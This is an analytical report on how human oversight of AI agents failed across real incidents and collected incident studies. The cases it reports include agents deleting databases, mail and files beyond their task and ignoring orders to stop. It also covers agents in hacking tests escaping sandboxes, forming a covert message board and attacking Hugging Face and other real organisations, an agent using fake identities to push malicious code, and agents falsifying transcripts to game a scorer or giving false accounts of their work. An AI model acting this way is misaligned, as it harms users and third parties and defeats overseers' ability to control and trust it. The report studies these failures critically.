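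Crane does not mention anyone watching the run live, but someone must have noticed the deletion quickly, because he was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The chain failed at its last step because the deletion was over in nine seconds, too soon for anyone to stop it. A user who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The same delay would have given Crane enough time to save the volume, and Railway has since applied it to its API as well.

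Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the volume belonged to the test copy. A reader can check the list against the agent's instructions, but the guess is harder to verify, for the same reason as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. Crane's best argument, which doesn't depend on the confession, is that written instructions only advise a model, so the token system and the API have to enforce the limits.

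Crane says less about his own company, PocketOS, which kept the token where its agent could read it and whose most recent separate backup was three months old. He had contacted lawyers by the time he posted, which gave him a reason to emphasise the vendors' faults. Abdelwahab uses the second half of his post to promote Railway's tools for agents. He claims that one of them makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" because it offers only predefined tools, but whether that is true depends on what those tools can do.

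### The assistant that emptied a mailbox

Summer Yue's job as director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab was to keep AI systems doing what people intend. In February 2026 she connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini at her home. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts from her posts that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting messages in bulk. Her orders to stop, sent from her phone, had no effect, so she had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

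Yue says the problem was that her mailbox was too big. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier text with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Yue says her instruction to wait for approval was lost during compaction. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, but she admitted that she might have missed one and had not fully worked out what happened.

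Yue had tested the agent on what she called her toy inbox, where it worked for weeks, and she said this had made her overconfident. That inbox may have been too small to reach the model's limit, in which case the test could not have revealed the fault.

Most of the oversight worked. Yue noticed the deletions, understood them at once and had full authority over her own mailbox. But she could not stop them in time, because the control that worked was on a machine in another room. She had also given the agent permission to delete mail, although the job she described only required reading it.

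How much she lost is unclear. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), a public catalogue entry based on a single press report, records only that it "attempted" to delete them. Neither mentions whether she recovered any. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Yue, although an AI safety specialist has little to gain from inventing what she called a "rookie mistake".

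After the deletions, the agent apologised, said it had saved a hard rule to ask for approval first, and promised that it would not happen again. Saving the rule in a file might protect it from compaction, but it was another written instruction, and nothing would force the model to follow it.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

The three cases so far became public because the people who lost data posted about them. A large company has less reason to do so. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour outage of a tool that customers use to examine their costs. The public learned of an AI connection two months later, when unnamed employees talked to the Financial Times.

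Four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon gave such tools the same permissions as their users, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one involving another Amazon AI tool small but "entirely foreseeable".

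Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the disruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It also said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

Amazon disputes less of the Financial Times's account in its post than the indignant tone implies. It does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment or that the interruption lasted 13 hours. It calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but it had told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The two statements are compatible if a second incident took place but did not affect customers.

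Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Broader permissions increase what the agent's commands can change, but the engineer should still have been asked to approve the deletion before it ran. Either the engineer approved it, perhaps without reading it closely, or somebody had switched the approval prompts off. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" fits the second possibility better, but Amazon has not explained which it was.

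In either case, no second person saw the plan before it took effect, so nobody else had the chance to use their authority to stop it. The service came back, and neither account mentions lost data. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would be a sensible response if the missing second approval had been part of the problem.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Amazon sells Kiro, and some of the employees were sceptical of AI tools and unhappy about a company target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week. But Amazon and the employees agree that an agent had more access than it should have had, which is the most important fact for judging the deployment.

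### The deleted season of Swedish television

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether an AI agent was responsible. The Swedish edition of the athletic competition show *The Challenge* lost its entire edit weeks before it was due to air. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor".

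The backup system had failed too. The raw footage survived, so the production team could edit the season again, though this meant months of work.

The two explanations may not conflict. Before the investigation, TV4's programme director ruled out an agent acting independently, but also said it was unclear what had happened. If an agent deleted the files because an employee gave it a careless instruction or access it should not have had, that would explain both TV4's account and that of Aftonbladet's sources. So would a human mistake that colleagues wrongly blamed on the new software. TV4 has not published the details of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone was watching or which step of the oversight failed.

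A server log might not settle it either, because if the agent worked through an employee's account, the log would record a deletion by that employee. Investigators would need the agent's own transcript to tell which of them made the deletion, and a company that had not kept one would have only its staff's recollections. The phrase "the human factor" also directs attention to whoever was closest to the server and away from whoever decided what the agent could access, a pattern Elish called a moral crumple zone.

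The case is too poorly documented to count as an example of an agent causing harm. Tom's Hardware calls the agent "unsupervised" in its headline, but notes that there are no reports of what the agent's job on the server was.

### AI text that nobody checked

An AI system with no access to other systems can still do damage if a person passes on what it wrote. The best-documented examples come from courts, because judges look up the cases that lawyers cite and publish their reasons when a case does not exist.

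In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London dealt together with two matters in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. In a housing claim against a London council, a barrister had cited five fictitious cases. She denied using AI to write the document, but the court concluded that she had either included false citations deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. In an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the legal research with the help of AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also told the profession's leaders to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not worked.

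Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with material fabricated by AI. It contained several hundred decisions by the end of 2025 and has grown since. It can only include fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about.

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. Deloitte issued a corrected version without the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The new version also disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model for part of the work. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee.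 The department said the recommendations were unaffected. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that AI had produced the errors, though such models are well known for inventing references.

The explanations that fit PocketOS don't fit these cases. The damage there took nine seconds, but here the text had no effect until a person signed or sent it, and each of those people had days or weeks to stop it. Checking would also have been quick. If looking up one citation takes three minutes, a solicitor could have checked all 45 in two and a quarter hours, in a dispute over £89 million. Oversight failed at the third step of the chain, because nobody opened the sources. Neither Deloitte, which wrote the report, nor the department that paid for it caught the false references, and an outsider who knew the subject noticed them.

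Automation bias explains some of this. Fabricated citations also lack the signs that tend to reveal a tired trainee's errors. They have plausible case names and correct formatting, and often support exactly the point the lawyer wants to make.

Engineers can also act on unchecked AI text when working on live systems. In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had several outages in one week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes the worst as a six-hour failure that blocked checkout and account access for millions of customers. Amazon acknowledged that AI played a part in one of that week's incidents, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has not said which incident this was, so it may not have been the six-hour failure.

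Amazon and the press disagree here too. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and that somebody deleted the reference before staff met to discuss it. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. Both could be true, since an engineer who types a command on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. The newsletter Last Week in AWS quotes Amazon as saying that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI". That is hard to accept, because the AI tool turned an outdated wiki page into confident advice, and an engineer who had opened the page might have noticed its age.

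### Are these ordinary IT failures?

Amazon's defence, that any tool or person could have done the same, also applies to other cases. Each agent that deleted data had access its task did not require, and several of the organisations lacked a recent, separate backup. Engineers knew how to prevent both problems long before AI agents existed. On this view, AI is incidental, and reporters mention it because it makes a better story.

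The best evidence for the objection comes from Railway's support forum. On April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume while trying to fix a fault (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The volume held the customer's live data, and the customer deleted it with the same command that PocketOS's agent later used. The post does not mention AI. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made on the website. So the danger did not depend on an agent, and at least one person at Railway knew about it before the PocketOS deletion.

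TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a developer's story from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. He had asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The first ten went well. For the last, the agent had to clear out an old test folder containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history he could have used to restore them. Most of the programmers who commented blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on another machine.

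The objection is largely right about remedies, because the measures that would have prevented these losses don't require any understanding of how a language model works. A separate test database would have protected Lemkin's records, a narrower token would have protected PocketOS's, and read-only access would have protected Yue's mail.

It is weaker as an account of causes. Most accidents require several conditions at once, and showing that one was necessary does not make the others unimportant. Gizmodo agreed with Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that no person did. That is fair, but it does not show that agents make such errors more often than people, and Amazon says it has seen no evidence that they do. A handful of cases cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble.

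An agent that is as careful as a person can still cause more accidents, because it does more. Suppose, for illustration, that each change to a hosting system has a one in 10,000 chance of deleting the wrong volume. An engineer who makes five changes a day would delete the wrong volume about once in 2,000 working days, or roughly eight years. An agent that makes 100 changes a day would do so about once in 100 days. Amazon may mean only that an agent is no worse than a person per change. But a weakness that a company could overlook for years when only people used the system can cause damage several times a year once an agent uses it.

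Speed is the most obvious thing an agent adds, and it matters most between meeting a problem and acting on it. The customer on Railway's forum destroyed a volume just as quickly as the agent did, because Railway's system did the deleting in both cases, and any script can erase several hundred files a second. But an engineer who plans to delete a database may hesitate over the command or mention it to a colleague, and someone else may then object. PocketOS's agent went from a mismatched credential to a deleted database without any such pause.

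Agents also act outside the scope of their tasks. An engineer asked to fix a fault in a test copy would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and try it on the hosting company's systems, and colleagues would call it misconduct if one did. Abdelwahab says that agents follow instructions less closely than people do, and that an agent often cannot tell which systems keep a business running. He works for a company with an interest in blaming the agent, but the sequence of events at PocketOS supports him. Many organisations leave spare keys unsecured because they trust their staff not to use them, and an agent can make that habit a serious weakness.

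Finally, a failed script usually leaves an error code, whereas an agent writes a fluent report on its own work, and people act on it. Replit's agent confidently told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, and he might have given up on data that he could still restore. False reports of success, like those Cragg described, are potentially worse because they give nobody a reason to check. Public reports will under-represent such cases because many of the people affected will not know that anything went wrong.

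Some agents' reports are accurate. The agent that wiped the 48,218 files immediately told its user to stop and read, correctly saying that it had broken something. The Replit agent's false message was just as direct, and Lemkin found out it was false only when he tried to restore the data.

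## Case reports from AI developers' own tests and research

Companies that build AI models also run them internally to train them and test their abilities. Hacking tests carry the most obvious risk, because testers give an agent something to break into and switch off the filters that would normally stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute each discovered that agents in such tests had targeted real organisations or people. All three had staff who understood AI agents better than those of almost any other deployer, so inexperience explains little of what went wrong.

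### The warnings at OpenAI

Many of OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. They could still reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to May 12, when an agent that lacked a file for a training task left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

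By May 26, agents had also used Artifactory to access the internet, which was forbidden. Around that date, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access, the two things that made the attack on Hugging Face possible more than six weeks later. The technical report does not mention any response to these findings.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to find and exploit software flaws, gained administrator control of Artifactory. The monitoring alert came on June 27. The on-call staff let the run continue even though they had worked out that agents in the test were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They may have done so because signs of hacking are easy to explain away during a hacking test.

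The agents overloaded Artifactory, causing it to fail late on July 4. A second alert came the next day, and this time responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and reported it to Artifactory's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. Yet the on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. This is a failure at the fifth step of the oversight chain, because the staff's knowledge did not reach the people with authority to act on it. The leaders treated the break-in as a software flaw, and rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board.

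The repair soon failed. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8 (UTC) and had set up a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks when the first board was available, so deleting the messages did not remove the behaviour.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is much harsher about the sighting in May. It treats a failure to notice as understandable, but not a failure to react once someone has seen agents messaging each other or using the internet. The criticism seems right about the internet access, even though hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were and a company that runs huge numbers of agents must see a lot of odd behaviour. The access broke an explicit restriction, and nobody needed a theory of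 how agents behave to recognise that.

### The attack and its discovery

Once the tests resumed, the agents moved too fast for any reviewer to follow. METR found that about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board by July 13, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On July 10 an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials it had found on the public internet. The next day agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They copied private code and collected more credentials.

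OpenAI's account mentions no alert between July 8 and July 18. In May and June, its staff had looked at what the agents were doing, and the later steps of the chain had failed. During the attack, nothing brought the agents to anyone's attention. OpenAI was monitoring agents' written reasoning at the time, but it focused on the agents its engineers used for coding and paid less attention to research and testing.

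Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to sort worrying signals from routine ones, but that software was slower to raise the alarm than the disclosure suggests. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27, which the IT company noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several layers of security had produced signals, but the system did not raise their severity, so nobody put them together while the attack was at its height, on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that this did not reliably happen before.

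The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days, including 7,677 on July 11, or more than five a minute. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the actions in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. The records were still hard to understand because the agents had disguised much of what they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

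The agents' last recorded action came on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. This was a success for the defenders, but the attack had already lost momentum. METR found that a large number of agent runs ended early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified. Its investigators do not know why these runs ended.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

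OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack while investigating a different attack. On July 19 its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, which agents in another test were breaking into. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and had taken control of an internal machine. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack on its systems. On July 21 OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

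OpenAI might have remained unaware for longer if the agents had left its own systems alone. It would probably have found out eventually, because Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. Shutting everything down took time even after July 20, and OpenAI found and stopped one more version of a model from the same family on July 29.

### Breaches found by searching old records

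On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April.

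The tests ran in environments connected with Irregular, a firm that builds and helps run such tests. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access, and neither company knew. In the most serious case, Claude could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

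In another case Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

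Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and identified all three incidents on the second. Three days later, it notified Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, but it could not reach the third. The transcripts had contained the evidence for about three months, but no alert had drawn attention to those runs and nobody had read the records closely enough. Anthropic says that monitoring the tests as they ran, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, would have helped.

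Anthropic contrasts its "proactive review" with OpenAI's experience, but "proactive" is a generous word for a search it began because OpenAI had just announced a disaster. Anthropic also points out that the affected organisations had not detected the breaches. This makes the review more valuable, but it also means the breaches might have stayed hidden if OpenAI's agents had not attacked a company that noticed.

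Irregular was also the testing firm in cases involving Meta's and Google's models. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta and Anthropic both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. If several developers depend on the same outside firm to keep their tests isolated, one misunderstanding about internet access could affect all of them, and each might assume that someone else had checked.

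OpenAI took longer to report another case. On June 18 an agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection. Such delays matter because an organisation that has not noticed a breach has no reason to search its records for damage.

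In the table, detection lag is the time from the start of an event until the responsible organisation learns of it. The table includes the runs at the AI Security Institute, which the next part describes.

| Event in 2026 | Responsible organisation learned of it | Discoverer | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents start a message board, May 12 | Around May 26 | An OpenAI team | About 2 weeks |
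| OpenAI agent accesses the Medicare portal, June 18 | August | OpenAI | 6 to 11 weeks |
| OpenAI agents take control of Artifactory, June 26 | July 5 | OpenAI's responders, after an outage | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11 | July 20 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days |
| First of Anthropic's three incidents, April | July 24 | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks |
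| Agents target real people in AI Security Institute tests, July 25 | July 28 | The institute's security monitoring | 3 days |

Among the cases with a known discovery date, the longest lag was at the organisation that had to search old transcripts. In the cases with shorter lags, discovery followed an alert, an outage or a victim's complaint. The table includes only cases that somebody eventually found, so it cannot show how long an undiscovered breach has lasted.

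A short lag does not guarantee a good outcome either, as the alert of June 27 showed. And the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems so fast that even a one-day lag would have been too long. OpenAI's best chance to prevent the damage was in the six weeks before the attack, when its staff already had warnings to act on.

### The maintainer who refused the code

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for risks before their public release. In an experiment described in its *Incident Report*, it ran seven models on simulated computer networks, 122 times in all. AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across ten of the runs. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything.

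In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it before it is added. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

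The human oversight came from a maintainer who had no connection with the test and did not know it was taking place. The maintainer was well placed to catch a suspicious proposal, because the project's rules required approval before it could go ahead and checking strangers' code is a large part of a maintainer's work. The maintainer also had the authority to refuse and, unlike a developer who wants an agent to finish a job, had nothing to gain by approving.

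This can't be relied on to happen every time. AISI says that several cases came close to ending differently, and that the outcome depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it. Another member of the public suspected that the agent's code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment, but a less careful person might have run it on an ordinary computer. Maintainers of popular projects may also receive many more such proposals as agents become cheaper, and their attention is limited.

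AISI detected the problem late but responded well. On the morning of July 28, three days after the behaviour began, its security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. At OpenAI, staff who linked the June 27 alert to a hacking test had left the test running. The responses may have differed partly because AISI's reviewers quickly found an attack on a named project outside the organisation.

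AISI had general security monitoring but none designed to follow the tests themselves. It says such monitoring might have caught the behaviour earlier. It also admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. This resembles the drift Vaughan described.

Nearly everything known about these runs comes from AISI. Scientific American also covered the maintainer's refusal, but reported that the government did not make AISI's staff available for comment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and has said that METR will conduct an independent review.

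### False entries in the transcripts

Oversight starts with a record of what happened, and in the Hugging Face case some of the records were false. METR's investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence in at least 96 of them (roughly 7%) that an agent had made the transcript show something other than what it had done. In one, a command should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

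The agents were trying to mislead the software that scored their test. They had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning was about the automated scorer, not human readers. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to mislead people.

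All the false entries that METR found were small, obvious tests of the method. A more careful falsification would be harder to detect, and the investigators say they cannot rule out having missed some. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which often stated the plan openly, and this helped the investigators. Transcripts with only actions and results would have contained less evidence.

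OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring software ultimately receives. But METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, which is hard to reconcile with this claim. Both could be right if the monitoring software reads a different record, or if OpenAI's statement covers a narrower set of attempts. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. I find METR's account more convincing on this point because it gives a count and an example, and METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

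The usual advice to keep logs where an agent cannot alter them would have defeated only some of the attempts. Agents that edited or deleted files on their own machines changed only copies, as several of them worked out. But the successful falsifications changed what went into the transcript, so secure storage would have preserved the false version. A deployer needs a second record from somewhere the agent does not control, such as network traffic or the system on the receiving end. Hugging Face's logs provided such a record here, but only because the agents had attacked the company.

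### Lax security or the models' conduct?

People disagree about whether to blame these incidents mainly on the organisations' security or on how the models behaved. The answer affects what a deployer should fix first.

The security argument starts with weaknesses at OpenAI. The company gave many agents the same credentials for a shared service that could reach the internet, and it restarted the tests after finding that agents had taken over that service. It also gave some agents tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents had large enough budgets to keep trying for days. Hugging Face had weaknesses too. noze points to an internal account that had administrator rights across several groups of machines because of a set-up error, and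 argues that ordinary mistakes like this turned a break-in into a serious incident.

Anthropic likewise calls its own case closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. There is a good argument for this, since Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access and asked it to break into something. The conclusion also suits Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic does accept that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have when it published the malicious package.

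The argument from the agents' conduct is strongest in the OpenAI case. Agents were told to use only one specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. In their reasoning, agents described the attack as arguably unauthorised. One agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

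More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. That figure does not describe how the models behave in general, because most of the agents that found the board had started looking for ways to cheat on an impossible task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them.

The agents' aim is also in dispute. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the whole attack was an attempt to cheat on the test and that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had the answers they needed and were trying to make them look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the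 check they were trying to get around, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

One way to test the two explanations is to run different models under the same security. In AISI's experiment, Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. The nine runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used. Anthropic's three models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 concluded, despite the signs, that the systems were simulated, and an unreleased model stopped. The three incidents differed in other ways, so, as Anthropic warns, they do not support firm conclusions.

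After the incident, OpenAI ran the reverse test, keeping the model and changing the set-up. It reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its commercial products, and found that attempts to compromise systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but an effect that large would be hard to dismiss. Together, the two comparisons suggest that neither explanation is enough by itself.

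AISI reached a similarly mixed view of its own case. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which would fit the idea that impossible tasks push agents into misconduct. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

A developer also has some responsibility for its models' conduct. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that led the attack and found that the process had rewarded some agents for cheating, and that agents had probed systems outside the task more often as training went on. An outside business that uses a model can blame the provider for this, but OpenAI was both provider and deployer.

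In judging whether a deployment was careless, I would give security more weight than the model's conduct. Developers run these tests because they do not yet know how a model will behave, so they cannot rely on it to behave well. AISI likewise concludes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. The model's conduct still matters a great deal, because it determines how strong the containment has to be. It matters even more in ordinary use, where an agent needs real access to do its job and the deployer cannot isolate it.

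METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. Almost all the data METR saw dated from July 7 or later, after the warnings. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but depends largely on OpenAI to know what its staff knew and when.

The outside account has limits. The investigators could not run the model that led the attack. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly out of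 worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have called in its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, though OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident. But the alert of June 27 had already given its staff two weeks' notice. A warning from the new system would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, which OpenAI's new response rules are supposed to ensure.

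## Incident counts and surveys of organisations

Case reports show how oversight of AI agents fails, but not how often. Researchers, public bodies and companies have therefore collected incidents in bulk, and others have surveyed organisations about their own checks. The collections range from 44 to about 19,000 cases, largely because their compilers define "incident" differently.

### 290 reports of misused files

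*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying ordinary use. "YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is developers' slang for letting an agent act without asking. The paper collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files.

Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where developers host code and report faults. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports cover 13 products, led by Claude Code with 97 and Codex with 61.

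Of the 290 reports about agents damaging files, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it had any effect.

The researchers classified 100 reports by hand and defined their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. This is a sensible way to handle a large collection, but reviewers who see the agent's label first may be inclined to accept it, an example of automation bias.

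The researchers traced causes to the model in 168 reports, to the harness in 218 and to the user's review in 105. These add up to more than 290 because one report can have several causes. In 130 reports the model took a wrong action, such as deleting files it had been told to archive. In 56 it failed to follow instructions, and 28 of those involved an instruction that had dropped out of the agent's working text during a long session. Summer Yue believes the same thing happened to her order to wait for approval. The most common weakness in the harness, found in 77 reports, was that its rules covered the agent's built-in tools but not the command line, so an agent that could not open a file with its reading tool could still print it with an ordinary command.

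In 80 of the 105 reports involving user review, the user had let the agent's actions go through automatically, and in 31 the user saw an approval prompt that did not explain what the action would do. These counts add up to 111, so six reports must fall into both groups.

An uninformative prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. When another user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex displayed a dense line of code with an option never to ask again about that editing command. Even a careful user could have approved either request without understanding it, which is a failure at the fourth step of the oversight chain. Automatic approval fails at the second step, because nobody is alerted to the action.

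Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. They say users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, but a collection of incidents cannot show how users fared when they kept the prompts on.

The reports also can't show whether switching the prompts off is dangerous, because that depends on what share of all sessions used automatic approval. It contributed to 28% of the reports. If 10% of sessions ran that way, they led to reports about 3.4 times as often as the rest. If 60% did, they led to reports about a quarter as often. The comparison between products has the same problem. Claude Code may have more reports than Codex simply because more people use it or because its users are more likely to complain on GitHub.

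The researchers assessed the damage in the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting or corrupting files accounted for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. The harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on in 42% of the reports. Where the report made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%.

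The researchers found that, among reports that gave enough detail, 40% of the harm was wholly or partly unrecoverable. The share among all accidents is probably lower, because a developer who can restore a file with one command has little reason to post about it. They also found that 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Security researchers reported the cases in that 8%, which typically involved silent theft of credentials. The true share of unnoticed harm could be much higher, because people cannot report damage they have not noticed.

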